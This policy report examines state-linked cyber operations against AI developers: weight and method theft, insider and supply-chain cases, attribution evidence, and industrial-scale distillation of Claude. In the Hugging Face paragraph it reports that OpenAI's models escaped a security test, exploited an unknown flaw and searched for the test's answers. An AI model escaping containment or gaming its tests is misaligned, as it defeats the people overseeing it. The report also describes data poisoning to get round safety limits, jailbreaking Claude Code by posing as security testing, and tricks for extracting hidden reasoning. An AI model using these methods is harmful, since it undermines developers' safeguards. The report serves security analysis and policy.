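# State-linked cyber operations against AI developers: the evidence, the security rules and the public money

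## What states can steal from AI developers or alter in their models

A large AI model is software whose behaviour comes mostly from its weights, which are billions of numbers set by an automatic procedure rather than by programmers. The developer designs the mathematical structure that contains the weights, then runs huge quantities of text, code and images through it while the procedure adjusts the weights until the model predicts that material well. The few companies that train the most capable models of their time, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, are called frontier developers.

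Governments use AI models for intelligence analysis, software and military work, which gives rival governments reasons to steal or sabotage them. An operation against a developer is state-linked if a government carries it out, or if someone else does so on a government's behalf or with its knowledge. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, notes that discussions of commercial security often leave out such attackers. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Security Priorities* that no single company can handle the threat from states, which is the main argument for public involvement. Some of them work for Irregular, which sells security testing to AI developers, and they disclose that their recommendations could enlarge its market.

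### From raw data to a working service

Developers scrape much of their training data from the public internet or buy it from commercial aggregators, so a thief gains little by copying the raw pages. The developer's selection and cleaning of the data are valuable, as are the examples that hired experts wrote. In *Securing data in the AI supply chain* (2025), the Atlantic Council argues for different protections for different kinds of data, since the risks range from errors to leaks to deliberate theft.

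An outsider can most easily tamper with a model while its developer is collecting training data. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, report that in 2025 one security researcher, known as "Pliny the Liberator", placed text in public code repositories that the Chinese developer DeepSeek used to train its R1 model. Users could then get round the model's safety limits. Planting text in training data in this way is called data poisoning.

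Pretraining comes next, the long and expensive run in which the model learns from the whole dataset. Post-training follows, a cheaper round in which developers teach the model to follow instructions and refuse some requests. A thief at this stage would look for source code and algorithmic insights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) defines these insights as the novel techniques and design know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper. An insight might be a new model design, a recipe for cleaning data at scale, a way to train a model on human ratings of its answers, or a trick that makes the finished model cheaper to run, but not textbook knowledge. Together, these insights matter a great deal because better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months between 2012 and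 2023.

Insights are hard to guard because they are spread across code, design documents, chat messages, slides for management and people's heads. Some take tens of thousands of lines of code to implement, while others fit into a few sentences, and an insight's value seems to have little connection to how hard it is to steal. The attention mechanism behind the transformer, the design on which today's language models are based, is compact enough that experts at a RAND workshop could imagine something similar leaking through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party.

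An intruder with write access during training can slip extra examples into the data or change the training code. Training produces the weights file, which the developer copies to data centres that often belong to a cloud company. Customers then reach the model through an app or a programming interface, and the weights are in use around the clock on machines that have to stay online.

Once a model is deployed, attackers can also steal customers' conversations. Banerjee and Aarne cite a survey in which 64% of US federal employees said they use AI daily or several times a week, so some of those conversations would interest a foreign intelligence service even if it had no use for the model. Someone who controls the serving machines could also replace the weights with an altered set or tamper with the software that runs the model.

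### Confidentiality and integrity

Security engineers treat theft and tampering as failures of two separate aims. Confidentiality means that secrets stay secret: weights, training data, methods, and what users type. Integrity means that nobody has secretly changed the weights, the data or the machines that train and run the model. (A third aim, availability, means that the service stays up. Developers lose revenue whenever it goes down, so they look after that one without much prompting.)

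Preventing files from leaving a developer's network does not stop a saboteur from tampering with its models, for example by poisoning web pages used for training. Sabotage is also a risk for open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download. The weights are not secret, but a bank or ministry that runs such a model still needs to know that nobody has planted a backdoor, meaning hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present.

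Tampering is also harder to detect afterwards. In ordinary software, a reviewer can compare the code line by line with an earlier version. Poisoned training examples alter the same numerical weights that hold everything else a model has learned, and Banerjee and Aarne point out that this leaves no obvious trace. They complain, with some justification, that most attention so far has gone to confidentiality.

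### Why a weights file is unusual loot

A model's weights are the product of nearly everything its developer spends on it. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both models from 2023. Costs have grown since then. *No one is safe*, a December 2026 article on the Greek news site ProtoThema, cites the Financial Times in putting the investment behind the most powerful models in the billions.

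The file is terabytes in size, which is small by data-centre standards. At one gigabit per second, a common speed for a business line, an attacker could copy two terabytes in about four and a half hours.

A thief who has the weights needs only the model's architecture, which is the structure the weights fit into, and computing power to run the model. A competent engineer may be able to infer the architecture from the weights. RAND put the cost of the computing power in 2024 at under half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words). Nobody monitors the stolen copy, and whoever runs it can leave out the safeguards that the developer applies to its public service.

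Copying a developer's file also leaves the original intact, so the only signs of a theft are in access logs and network traffic, if someone records and checks them. RAND counts the files' size as an advantage for defenders, because large transfers are easier to spot or block. But this advantage helps only a developer that watches its outgoing traffic closely, and a patient intruder can send a file out in small pieces. RAND adds that most intrusions by well-organised, persistent groups go on for years before anyone discovers them.

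No one can get a stolen copy of a model's weights back. RAND counts one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly, and cites press reports about a Meta model in 2023 and a model from the French developer Mistral in early 2024. Once weights are public, whether by accident or by the developer's choice, guarding the remaining copies is pointless. Theft therefore matters only for models whose weights are still private.

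Stolen weights give a thief a working model immediately, with no need for research of its own. A stolen insight does not, but it may improve every model the thief trains afterward, provided the thief has the chips, data and engineers to use it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues suggest that some insights could be worth more than any single model to a state with a serious AI industry.

### The ways in

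RAND lists 38 methods of obtaining model weights, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 for obtaining insights. Most follow one of five routes, and a real operation can combine several.

Remote intrusion is the familiar method of theft. The US Justice Department (2025) unsealed charges against Yin Kecheng and Zhou Shuai, two alleged members of a Chinese hacking group that security firms call APT27 or Silk Typhoon. According to the indictments, between 2013 and 2024 they and their partners exploited flaws in victims' networks, explored them, and installed malware that let them return. They then allegedly identified valuable data and moved it to servers they controlled (exfiltration). The victims included American technology companies, though the department's announcement names no AI developer. Both men were still at large when the department announced the charges, and no court has tested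 the allegations.

States can also reach AI developers through their suppliers and cloud hosts. In the SolarWinds campaign, which came to light in 2020, intruders hid malicious code in an update to widely used network-management software, which customers then installed. The Atlantic Council, in *Untangling the Russian Web* (2022), describes the campaign as espionage against dozens of US government agencies and thousands of companies. AI developers similarly depend on outside code, chips and data centres.

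An insider threat is anyone with legitimate access who does harm, whether willing, bribed, coerced or deceived. Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, uploaded more than 2,000 pages of the company's confidential AI material to a personal cloud account in 2022 and 2023 while secretly working with two Beijing technology companies, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Ex-Google engineer convicted of stealing AI trade secrets to benefit China* (2026). He told potential investors that copying Google's technology would make it possible to build an AI supercomputer.

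Attacks that require physical access can be simple. RAND cites a USB cable, sold for $180, that gives an attacker full remote control of the device someone plugs it into. A visitor or a cleaner could leave one on a desk.

The last route is distillation, in which a customer buys access to a public AI service, questions it in bulk and trains another model on the answers, without taking the original model's weights. The US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI say in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) that Chinese companies do this through premium subscriptions shared by whole teams and through grey-market resellers, known as "transfer stations", that evade the developers' regional bans.

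The 32 experts whom RAND interviewed largely agreed about how likely ordinary hacking was, but differed widely about suppliers, physical access and spies. They did come to share a concern about insiders. The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted rated human routes as highly feasible for stealing insights, even for the weakest class of attacker. A government that pays only for better firewalls would leave much of this risk unaddressed.

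### Who did it, and on whose orders

Attribution means judging who is behind an intrusion, and it is always somewhat uncertain. Lin's *Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents* distinguishes three answers that people often confuse: the machine the attack came from, the person who carried it out, and the party ultimately responsible.

In an example Lin invented, someone takes over a Defense Department computer in San Francisco. Its logs contain the address of a machine in Arkansas, and the internet provider, under subpoena, identifies the subscriber as Karen, aged 84. Investigators find malware on her computer that keeps contacting an address in Greece. The man at the keyboard there is George, a Chinese citizen who belongs to a Russian crime group. The head of that group recently had dinner with a friend in Russian intelligence, who mentioned trouble with the San Francisco facility but said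 nothing about hacking. Forensic work may lead investigators to George if the provider kept its records and Greece cooperates, but log files cannot show what the friend meant at dinner.

So investigators combine different kinds of evidence. *Six signals for threat attribution* lists the choice of victim, the apparent intent, the attackers' working habits, their tools, traces of identity, and the servers and accounts they used. In the case against Yin, the Justice Department says the servers behind a 2024 break-in at the US Treasury belonged to an account that Yin and his partners had set up, and that they used the same account to rent servers for other attacks. Governments can also draw on human sources, intercepted communications and sensors they had already planted in a rival's networks.

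A single clue about who carried out an attack can mislead. The Cipher Brief's *The Cyber-Intelligence Nexus* gives the example of a Cyrillic keyboard setting, which fits a Russian intelligence officer, a Russian criminal with no state support, or a foreigner posing as either. Outsiders also often can't check the reasoning behind an attribution. *State Responsibility and Attribution of Cyber Intrusions After Tallinn 2.0* recounts that US officials published no evidence when they publicly blamed Russia in October 2016 for hacking the Democratic National Committee. Readers of such a statement have to rely on its stated level of confidence and their trust in the agency that issued it.

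Even a firm identification of the hackers does not establish what role the state played. *Beyond Attribution* (Healey, 2012) distinguishes attacks that governments ignore, encourage, support or conduct. Broad labels blur these distinctions. *Cyber red flags*, by the think tank interface, calls an attack "state-backed" whether a government encouraged, supported or conducted it.

American prosecutors allege that i-Soon, a Chinese hacking contractor, broke into some targets at the request of China's security ministries. It hacked others on its own initiative, they say, and then offered the data to at least 43 different bureaus of those ministries. The state directed the first kind of operation and was a customer for the second, though i-Soon may have known what the ministries would buy. The distillation advisory makes a weaker claim than either. The three agencies say that the Chinese companies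 acted "likely with the knowledge of the Chinese government", but not that the government ordered them to act.

Australia's published position, reproduced by CCDCOE, a NATO-accredited research centre in Estonia, gives examples of when a state is legally responsible for a cyber operation. They cover operations by the state's own organs, by people exercising governmental authority, and by outsiders acting under the state's direction or control. The examples do not include a state merely knowing about an operation.

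Criminal courts are stricter still. In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. In August the judge threw out the espionage counts for lack of evidence that Ding intended to benefit the Chinese government or knew the theft would, according to ChinaTechNews' *Federal Judge Reverses Ex-Google Engineer's Conviction in AI Trade Secrets Case* (2026). MLex reports in *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* that the theft convictions stand and Ding is appealing. The same article says that the State Department has nevertheless imposed sanctions, which don't require proof to a jury, on Ding's business network.

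### Questions for judging a government's response

Public cases are a poor guide to how much goes on. Many of the national security experts who spoke to RAND said that the vast majority of the best-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. Whether a government's protection of AI developers matches the threat depends on questions that are best taken in this order, because the early answers set the standard for the later ones:

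1. What have state-linked intruders done to AI developers so far, and who says so?
2. How much can a rival copy through a public service without breaking in?
3. What would a state gain from a stolen model?
4. Which attackers can the developers keep out today?
5. What would it take to keep out the strongest states, and what would that cost in money and speed?
6. What do laws and voluntary agreements oblige developers to do?
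7. Who makes sure that nobody has altered the models or their training data?
8. What does public money pay for?
9. Who tests the defences, and what happens after a theft?
10. Do the measures, taken together, match the threat?

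## The public record of state-linked intrusions

Few attacks on AI developers have become public, and fewer are known to involve a state. The table sorts the main cases by how far the intruders got. It includes thefts by criminals and by one employee, because a state could use the same routes or buy what the thieves took.

| How far it went | Date | Target | What the intruders reached | Who attributed it, and how firmly |
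|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attempt | May 2024 | People tied to one US AI organisation | Nothing, as far as anyone has said | Proofpoint, a security firm, called the senders "Chinese-speaking" and named no state |
| Business systems | Early 2023 | OpenAI | An internal discussion forum | OpenAI believed the hacker was a private individual |
| Business systems | November 2023 to January 2024 | Microsoft | Senior staff's email, and later some source code | Microsoft firmly blamed a Russian state group |
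| Business systems, through a supplier | Year to March 2026 | Users of Axios, a free code package | Unknown; millions of users probably exposed | CrowdStrike, a security firm, named a North Korean group |
| Business systems, through a supplier | October 2026 | Users of LiteLLM, a free AI tool | Passwords and keys for cloud accounts | Nobody has named the attacker; the pattern looks criminal |
| Methods | May 2022 to April 2023 | Google | Over 2,000 pages on AI chips and data centres | A jury convicted an employee; the judge found intent to benefit China's government unproven |
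| Methods or data | March 2026 | Mercor, which supplies training data | Up to four terabytes, by the thieves' own account | Security researchers blame criminals |
| Weights | None | None | No confirmed public case | None |

Only two of these cases have a firm attribution to a state. Microsoft blamed Russia for one, and CrowdStrike blamed North Korea for the other. Nothing public suggests that either group was looking for AI models. In the Google case, where the thief came closest to a developer's core methods, the link to a government failed in court.

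### Break-ins and attempts at OpenAI and Microsoft

In May 2024 someone with a free email account wrote to fewer than ten people, all with ties to the same American AI organisation. The sender posed as a user having trouble with an AI tool and attached a zip file that supposedly explained the problem but contained malware. According to Axios' *Artificial intelligence experts are under cyberattack*, the malware was nearly identical to files Cisco had found the previous November in attacks on people in Central and East Asia.

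Criminals usually send such emails to as many people as they can, so the short list of recipients suggests that the senders wanted something from this organisation in particular. That is some evidence of espionage, but Proofpoint did not name a government or the victim. In October 2024 OpenAI said that a group it suspected of being based in China had sent the same kind of email to OpenAI employees, without success.

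In early 2023, a hacker got into an online forum where OpenAI employees discussed the company's newest technology. The New York Times, which broke the news in July 2024, reported that the hacker copied details from the discussions but did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. Executives told the staff and the board in April 2023. They did not tell the public, since no customer data had been stolen, and they did not tell the FBI, since they believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government.

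That belief may well be right, but nobody outside the company has publicly tested it. The forum was also a better target than it sounds, because some of the most valuable insights in AI can be stated in a few sentences.

The attribution is much firmer for the break-in at Microsoft, which develops its own models and hosts OpenAI's. In late November 2023 intruders tried common passwords against many accounts (a method called password spraying) and got into an old test account that did not require a second login step. From there they reached the email of senior executives and security and legal staff. Microsoft detected the intrusion in January 2024 and blamed Midnight Blizzard, the group behind the SolarWinds campaign. The American and British governments say the group is part of Russia's foreign intelligence service.

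The intruders first searched the mailboxes for what Microsoft knew about them. In March 2024 Microsoft added that they had used secrets found in the emails to reach some of its source code and internal systems. It did not report the loss of any AI model. Still, a state service used a forgotten account to spend weeks inside one of the world's largest AI companies, and could have looked for other things.

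### Linwei Ding and Google's supercomputer files

Linwei Ding's theft from Google is the best-documented loss of an AI developer's methods. The US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* lists what the stolen files described: Google's custom AI chips, its systems of graphics processors, a network card for moving data quickly between machines, and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer. The list covers the infrastructure used to build AI models but includes no model weights.

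Ding began uploading files to a personal cloud account in May 2022 and continued for about a year. About a month after the uploads began, Ding was discussing a job as chief technology officer of a young Chinese company, and by early 2023 was setting up another company, Zhisuan. While Ding was in China promoting Zhisuan, prosecutors said, an intern used Ding's Google badge to make it look as if Ding was at the office. In December 2023, less than two weeks before resigning from Google, Ding downloaded the files to a personal computer.

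A grand jury indicted Ding in March 2024, and prosecutors widened the case in February 2025 to seven counts of economic espionage and seven of theft of trade secrets. Economic espionage requires that the thief intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government. It carries up to 15 years in prison per count, compared with ten for theft of trade secrets.

To prove that extra element, prosecutors relied partly on Ding's application to a Shanghai government "talent plan", which encourages skilled people to come and work in China. In the application, Ding promised to help bring the country's computing infrastructure up to the international level. The Justice Department also said that Ding meant to help two entities controlled by the Chinese government. Ding's lawyer told the jury that Ding had never used, transferred or tried to sell the files, according to Bloomberg Government's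 *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer's Intent* (2026).

The jury convicted Ding on all 14 counts in January 2026. In August, Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the seven espionage counts (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). The order, quoted in Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*, depends on what Ding knew or intended between May 2022 and April 2023, when he uploaded the files. The talent-plan application, from late 2023, shows what he hoped to do with the knowledge by then, but it is weaker evidence of what he intended while copying the files.

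On 1 September Judge Chhabria sentenced Ding to 12 months minus one day in prison and two years of supervised release, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*. Ding must also pay more than $189,000 in restitution. The defence had asked for three months of home confinement. Chhabria considered the standard range of zero to six months too light for what he called a "systematic, brazen effort to steal Google's property".

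Ding is appealing, MLex reported, and the Justice Department is appealing the loss of the espionage counts, according to Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026). The State Department announced the sanctions on 19 October. They cover Zhisuan, the start-up programme MiraclePlus and three firms linked to MiraclePlus. The department says that MiraclePlus gave Zhisuan seed money in return for a stake. MiraclePlus denies having invested in Zhisuan, according to The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case*.

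Prosecutors charged no Chinese official, and the public accounts of the trial mention no agency that ordered the theft. On Healey's scale of state involvement, the evidence fits "encouraged" at most, because the Chinese government offered rewards for bringing expertise home and an ambitious engineer wanted them. The degree of state involvement made little practical difference to Google, since its files were stolen either way and a check on large uploads to personal accounts would have helped whatever the engineer's motive was.

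### Thefts through suppliers

Mercor, a start-up valued at $10 billion, hires lawyers, doctors, engineers and journalists to write training examples for Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Its files may hold details of how these four competitors train their models. A group called TeamPCP compromised Trivy, a security scanner, to steal the password of someone who could publish LiteLLM, a free tool that connects applications to AI services. On 27 March 2026 the group uploaded two malicious versions of LiteLLM to the public library from which programmers download Python code.

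The malicious versions of LiteLLM were online for forty minutes, according to Clubic's *Les secrets les mieux gardés de l'IA menacés après une fuite*. They contained malware that collected login credentials. Ofonagoro's *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations* (2026) reported that the malware may have reached more than 2,500 organisations.

The extortion gang Lapsus$ then offered for sale what it said was Mercor's data: 939 gigabytes of source code, 211 gigabytes of user records and about three terabytes of recorded interviews. Mercor confirmed the breach but not the size or authenticity of the data, according to Biometric Update's *AI company's breached biometrics, ID document images make deepfake fraud easier*. Meta stopped all work with Mercor. OpenAI investigated but continued its projects, Google began assessing the damage, and Anthropic did not comment.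 Clubic reports that the developers worried less about personal data than about their labelling instructions, criteria for choosing data and training strategies.

The public evidence points to crime. Allan Liska, an analyst at the security firm Recorded Future, called TeamPCP clearly financially motivated, although the group also released a program that wipes servers set to Iran's time zone, which doesn't fit that motive well. Australian police have since charged two alleged members. But a government could buy stolen data as easily as anyone else, so knowing that criminals stole the files doesn't settle who ends up with them.

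In October 2026, a second attack hit LiteLLM's users. *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026) reports that the project traced the attack to a key it accidentally published in May. Staff removed the file but never cancelled the key. An attacker used the key to publish another malicious version of LiteLLM, which users downloaded about 49,000 times in roughly two hours. Within hours, the attacker was testing stolen Amazon cloud accounts to see which AI models they could run. Criminals do this to use AI services at someone else's expense. No victim has publicly confirmed a breach.

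The only supplier case attributed to a state is the compromise of Axios, a code package with 100 million downloads a week. CrowdStrike attributes it to a North Korean group it calls Stardust Chollima. The attack probably exposed millions of users, some of whom may work on AI, but CrowdStrike named no AI developer among the victims in its announcement.

### CrowdStrike's 58%

CrowdStrike (2026), the source of the Axios case, also found that groups linked to China accounted for more than 58% of state-sponsored targeted intrusions against technology firms between April 2025 and March 2026. That figure was reported much more widely than the Axios case. In June CrowdStrike headlined a press release with the claim that China steals the AI capabilities it can't build. The Washington Times (2026) then reported that Chinese hackers were increasing attacks aimed at stealing advanced American AI.

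The 58% figure does not support either statement. It is a share, so it would stay the same if every country's hackers doubled or halved their efforts. It also covers far more than AI. TechInformed describes the sector as including computer hardware, IT services and consulting, semiconductors and software. One of the Chinese groups, Sunrise Panda, mainly targeted mail systems in East and Southeast Asia that might carry government correspondence. The text of CrowdStrike's blog post is more cautious than its headline. It describes AI capabilities as "likely" a high-value target for China and gives no count of thefts from AI developers.

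The full split is 58.5% for China, 22% for North Korea, 14.6% for Iran and 4.9% for Russia. Neither the blog post nor the press release gives the total number of intrusions. The smallest total that produces those percentages is 41, divided 24, 9, 6 and 2, though larger totals would also fit. If the total was 41, reclassifying one case attributed to China would lower China's share by more than two points.

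CrowdStrike also left Famous Chollima, the most active North Korean group it tracks, out of the split because, it says, the group's many cases would have skewed the comparison. Members of the group use false identities to get remote jobs at technology companies, mostly to earn money for the regime. They accounted for 47% of all state-sponsored "hands-on-keyboard" intrusions in the sector, in which a person works inside the victim's systems rather than relying entirely on automated malware.

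If both percentages count the same kind of event, which is not clear, adding the group back would change the headline by cutting China's share to about 31% and raising North Korea's to about 59%. Leaving out wage fraud makes sense for a measure of espionage, but less sense for an AI developer deciding how carefully to check job applicants, since the FBI warned in January 2025 that North Korean workers had also taken proprietary data from their employers.

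Ordinary criminals carried out 65% of hands-on intrusions against technology firms. CrowdStrike sells protection against all of these groups, which is a good reason to read the headline sceptically, though not to doubt its counts. The study does support the conclusion that Chinese state-linked groups regularly break into technology companies and are interested in intellectual property. AI developers are obvious targets for such groups, but the groups' success rate against them remains unknown.

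### How capable the attackers are

Attacks on other victims suggest what an AI developer would face. In September 2025 hackers used Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, against about 30 organisations, including large technology firms, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. They got round the model's safeguards by presenting their commands as legitimate security testing. Anthropic estimated that the model did 80 to 90% of the work and that people stepped in for a handful of important decisions. Only a few of the attempts succeeded, according to Fox Business' *Chinese hackers weaponize Anthropic's AI in first autonomous cyberattack targeting global organizations*.

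Anthropic said "with high confidence" that the Chinese government had backed the campaign. No independent agency had confirmed this when Fox Business published its article. The hackers misused Anthropic's product as customers, so the case is evidence of what state-linked groups can do, but not an example of theft from a developer.

The New York Times reported on 4 December 2026 that, according to American officials, hackers tied to China were probably behind breaches at several government agencies, including sensitive networks used by the CIA and FBI. The hackers used Artex, an AI tool that automates attacks and lets its users target many organisations in quick succession, according to The Straits Times' *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports*.

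A Chinese engineer had released Artex that summer to help organisations defend themselves. Republic World's *China-Linked Hackers Target FBI, CIA Networks Using AI-Powered Tool Artex* says it bombards targets with attempts to exploit known but unpatched flaws. CISA, the US cyber defence agency, warned the same week that it was seeing such tools more and more often.

The Times report suggests that AI developers have less time than before to install security fixes. An organisation that took two weeks to install an update could once hope that no capable attacker would target it in that time, but automated tools make that hope unrealistic. The report names no AI developer as a victim and does not show that the attackers found flaws that were new to the defenders. The extent of the breaches is still unclear.

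Automation also makes it harder to tell from the skill of an attack whether a state was behind it. In July 2026 Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and datasets, warned that an intruder had exposed internal data and user credentials. ITPro's *An 'unprecedented cyber incident'* reports that, after days of speculation about an outside AI agent, OpenAI admitted its own models were responsible. The models had escaped from a security test and searched for its answers. They used a previously unknown software flaw, which investigators might once have taken as a sign of a well-funded intelligence service.

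### China's denials and accusations

China denies all of these accusations. Its embassy in Washington responded to the CrowdStrike study by saying that China opposes hacking and fights it in accordance with the law. It called Anthropic's attribution "unfounded speculation" and the Artex story disinformation for political purposes. After the sanctions in the Ding case, China's commerce ministry said the country's progress in AI came from long-term research and had nothing to do with stealing trade secrets. The ministry also rejected American complaints about distillation, as reported in The Straits Times' *China says US accusations of AI theft are 'groundless'*.

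These blanket denials would read the same whether the accusations were true or false. But the accusers often publish few details that anyone could answer. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, an American group concerned with AI risks, praised Anthropic for its openness but asked how it had identified the hackers as Chinese-backed and which organisations they had attacked. MiraclePlus's denial is more useful than Beijing's because it concerns a specific investment that company records could confirm or rule out.

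In July 2026 China in turn accused American AI companies of training their models on Chinese examples. Earlier, in January 2025, DeepSeek limited new registrations as its R1 model was becoming famous, and blamed large-scale malicious attacks. Chinese state media then quoted a Chinese security firm, QiAnXin, which had traced the attacking machines to addresses in the United States. This is weak evidence by the standard applied to American claims, because an address identifies only a machine. The attacks also seem to have aimed to disrupt DeepSeek's service and guess its users' passwords, not to steal its models.

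The spying is unlikely to be one-sided. When asked about the Artex breaches, President Trump said, "We spy on China, they spy on us," and added that he thought America did it better.

### Whether anyone has stolen model weights

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, and none appears to have come to light in the year since. The leaks of Meta's and Mistral's models that RAND counts differ from such theft because both began with people the developers had given access to, and no one has tied either to a state.

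Perhaps no state-linked group has managed to steal a model's weights. The files are large, developers guard them more closely than email, and a stolen model loses much of its value when a better one comes out a few months later. American agencies also say that Chinese companies go to great trouble to copy American models through their public answers, which would be a strange use of money for anyone who already had the weights. This last point is weaker evidence than the others, because an intelligence service that had stolen a model might keep it for its own work and never tell the country's commercial developers.

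It's also possible that thefts have happened and the victims don't know or haven't said. Google employed Ding for more than a year and a half after the first upload. OpenAI kept its forum break-in from the public for over a year. Lapsus$ advertised what it stole because it wanted buyers, but a spy who had copied model weights would have good reason to keep quiet. So spies are probably underrepresented in the public record compared with criminals. Good defences alone can't explain the lack of known thefts, because security reviews reported by the Financial Times in December 2026 found that Anthropic's and OpenAI's models were still vulnerable to sophisticated state-backed hackers.

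What the lack of publicly known thefts shows depends on how likely a theft would be to become public. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer would notice one theft in three and that half of those noticed would become public. Each theft would then have a one-in-six chance of becoming public. If three thefts had taken place, the chance of hearing about none of them would be (5/6)³, or about 58%. For ten thefts it would be about 16%, and for thirty less than half a percent. On these assumptions, the lack of public reports is good evidence against dozens of thefts but hardly any evidence against two or three, which could be all a government needs.

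Better evidence would have to come from inside the companies. Outside investigators could search developers' old access logs and network records for large or unusual transfers. Finding none would be evidence against a theft if the records were complete and went back years, but very weak evidence if the developer had deleted them after 90 days. Developers could also report break-ins confidentially to a government office that published yearly totals. Those totals would show how many cases newspapers miss, but they would leave out thefts that developers didn't notice.

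Developers could also train each model to give an unusual answer to a secret question, then ask rival services that question. A match would strongly suggest copying, though investigators would still have to rule out distillation. The method would miss a copied model that a state ran only on its own machines. Evidence of such copying would most likely come from defectors, intercepted messages or leaks, such as the February 2024 leak of internal files from i-Soon, a Chinese hacking contractor.

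The most practical step is to measure how often developers would detect a theft. A hired team could try several times to copy a dummy weights file out of a developer's network, using the methods of a patient state attacker. If the developer caught nearly every attempt, the absence of known thefts in the last row of the table would start to be reassuring, but it would offer little comfort if the team kept succeeding.

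## Copying a model through its answers

A developer that caught every attempt to copy its weights would still be vulnerable to distillation, because a rival needs only the model's answers, which the developer sells to customers.

### From questions to a trained model

Distillation uses a strong model, the teacher, to improve a weaker one, the student. The student has usually already gone through pretraining. Engineers write prompts about something the student does badly, such as finding bugs in large programs. Software sends the prompts to the teacher and saves the answers. The engineers check the answers, for example by running the code to see if it works, then throw out the bad ones and train the student on the rest.

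During training, the student receives a prompt and the start of the teacher's answer, and gives a probability to every word that could come next. If it gives the teacher's next word probability *p*, its error is −ln *p*, which is 1.61 when *p* is 20% and 0.22 when *p* is 80%. Training adjusts the student's weights to reduce this error until the student answers such prompts much as the teacher would. The teacher's owner can also train the student on the probabilities the teacher gave to all the other words. An outsider usually sees only the text, and so needs more examples.

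The number of examples can still be small. *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (Khaleej Times, 2026), for which Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, describes a 2024 project at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. Researchers there selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model and had a second OpenAI model translate them. They used the resulting 10,750 examples, in two languages, to further train one of Alibaba's Qwen models.

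The teacher can also grade the student's answers. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports that DeepSeek had Anthropic's model Claude grade answers against a scoring guide. In this kind of training, the student tries a task and receives a score, and training adjusts its weights to raise later scores, so the student doesn't have to imitate the teacher's wording.

Distillers most want the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. This reasoning shows how to break a hard problem into parts and recover from a mistake, while the answer may be just a number. Anthropic therefore gives customers a summary of Claude's reasoning and a code that its own systems can use to look up the full text later. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes how the Chinese developer Moonshot AI saved these codes, opened new sessions and got Claude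 to turn them back into the full reasoning. Another Chinese developer tried more than 12,000 requests, each with a different trick, and built a larger campaign on the few that worked.

### What the student learns

Distillation works well for coding, data analysis, logical reasoning and the use of software tools. Anthropic found that distillation can produce large gains in these areas with fewer exchanges than the Chinese companies collected. It also found that a distilled model can help with dangerous work in biology or hacking even when the collected answers hardly mention those subjects. Anthropic wants governments to act against distillation, so independent replication would be valuable. But the second finding is plausible, because people who learn to reason better in one field usually get better at others.

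The student does not learn everything the teacher can do, and its developer still needs chips to train and run it. The teacher's safeguards don't reliably carry over either. A distiller can delete the teacher's refusals from the training data so that the student learns from none of them.

Developers routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones for customers. Anthropic calls distillation legitimate and widely used, and so do the American agencies that accuse Chinese firms of abusing it, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*. The agencies object to distilling someone else's model in secret and without permission.

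### The campaigns against Claude

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot, and about 150,000, or less than 1%, to DeepSeek, the best known of the three. Anthropic said that when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

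Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. The developers distilling Claude went through resellers that open accounts in bulk with false identities and stolen credit cards. One such network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillers' requests with those of ordinary customers. Resellers also use access keys stolen from legitimate businesses. Distillation may therefore involve theft even if nobody breaks into the AI developer's systems.

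By September the numbers were much larger. Anthropic now named seven Chinese companies and called Alibaba's campaign the largest it had measured. The daily averages below are Anthropic's totals divided by the number of days in each period.

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Average per day | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | 1.6 million | Added an instruction to each request that made Claude write out its reasoning |
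| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | 250,000 | Passed its own customers' requests to Claude and kept some of the exchanges |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | 860,000 | Did the same with selected customers who used certain coding tools |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 200,000 | Collected Claude's reasoning, then had Claude tidy it up for training |
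| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | 20,000 | Replayed its customers' conversations through Claude |
| MiniMax | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Ran a reseller through a shell company |
| SenseTime | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Bought transcripts from data vendors |

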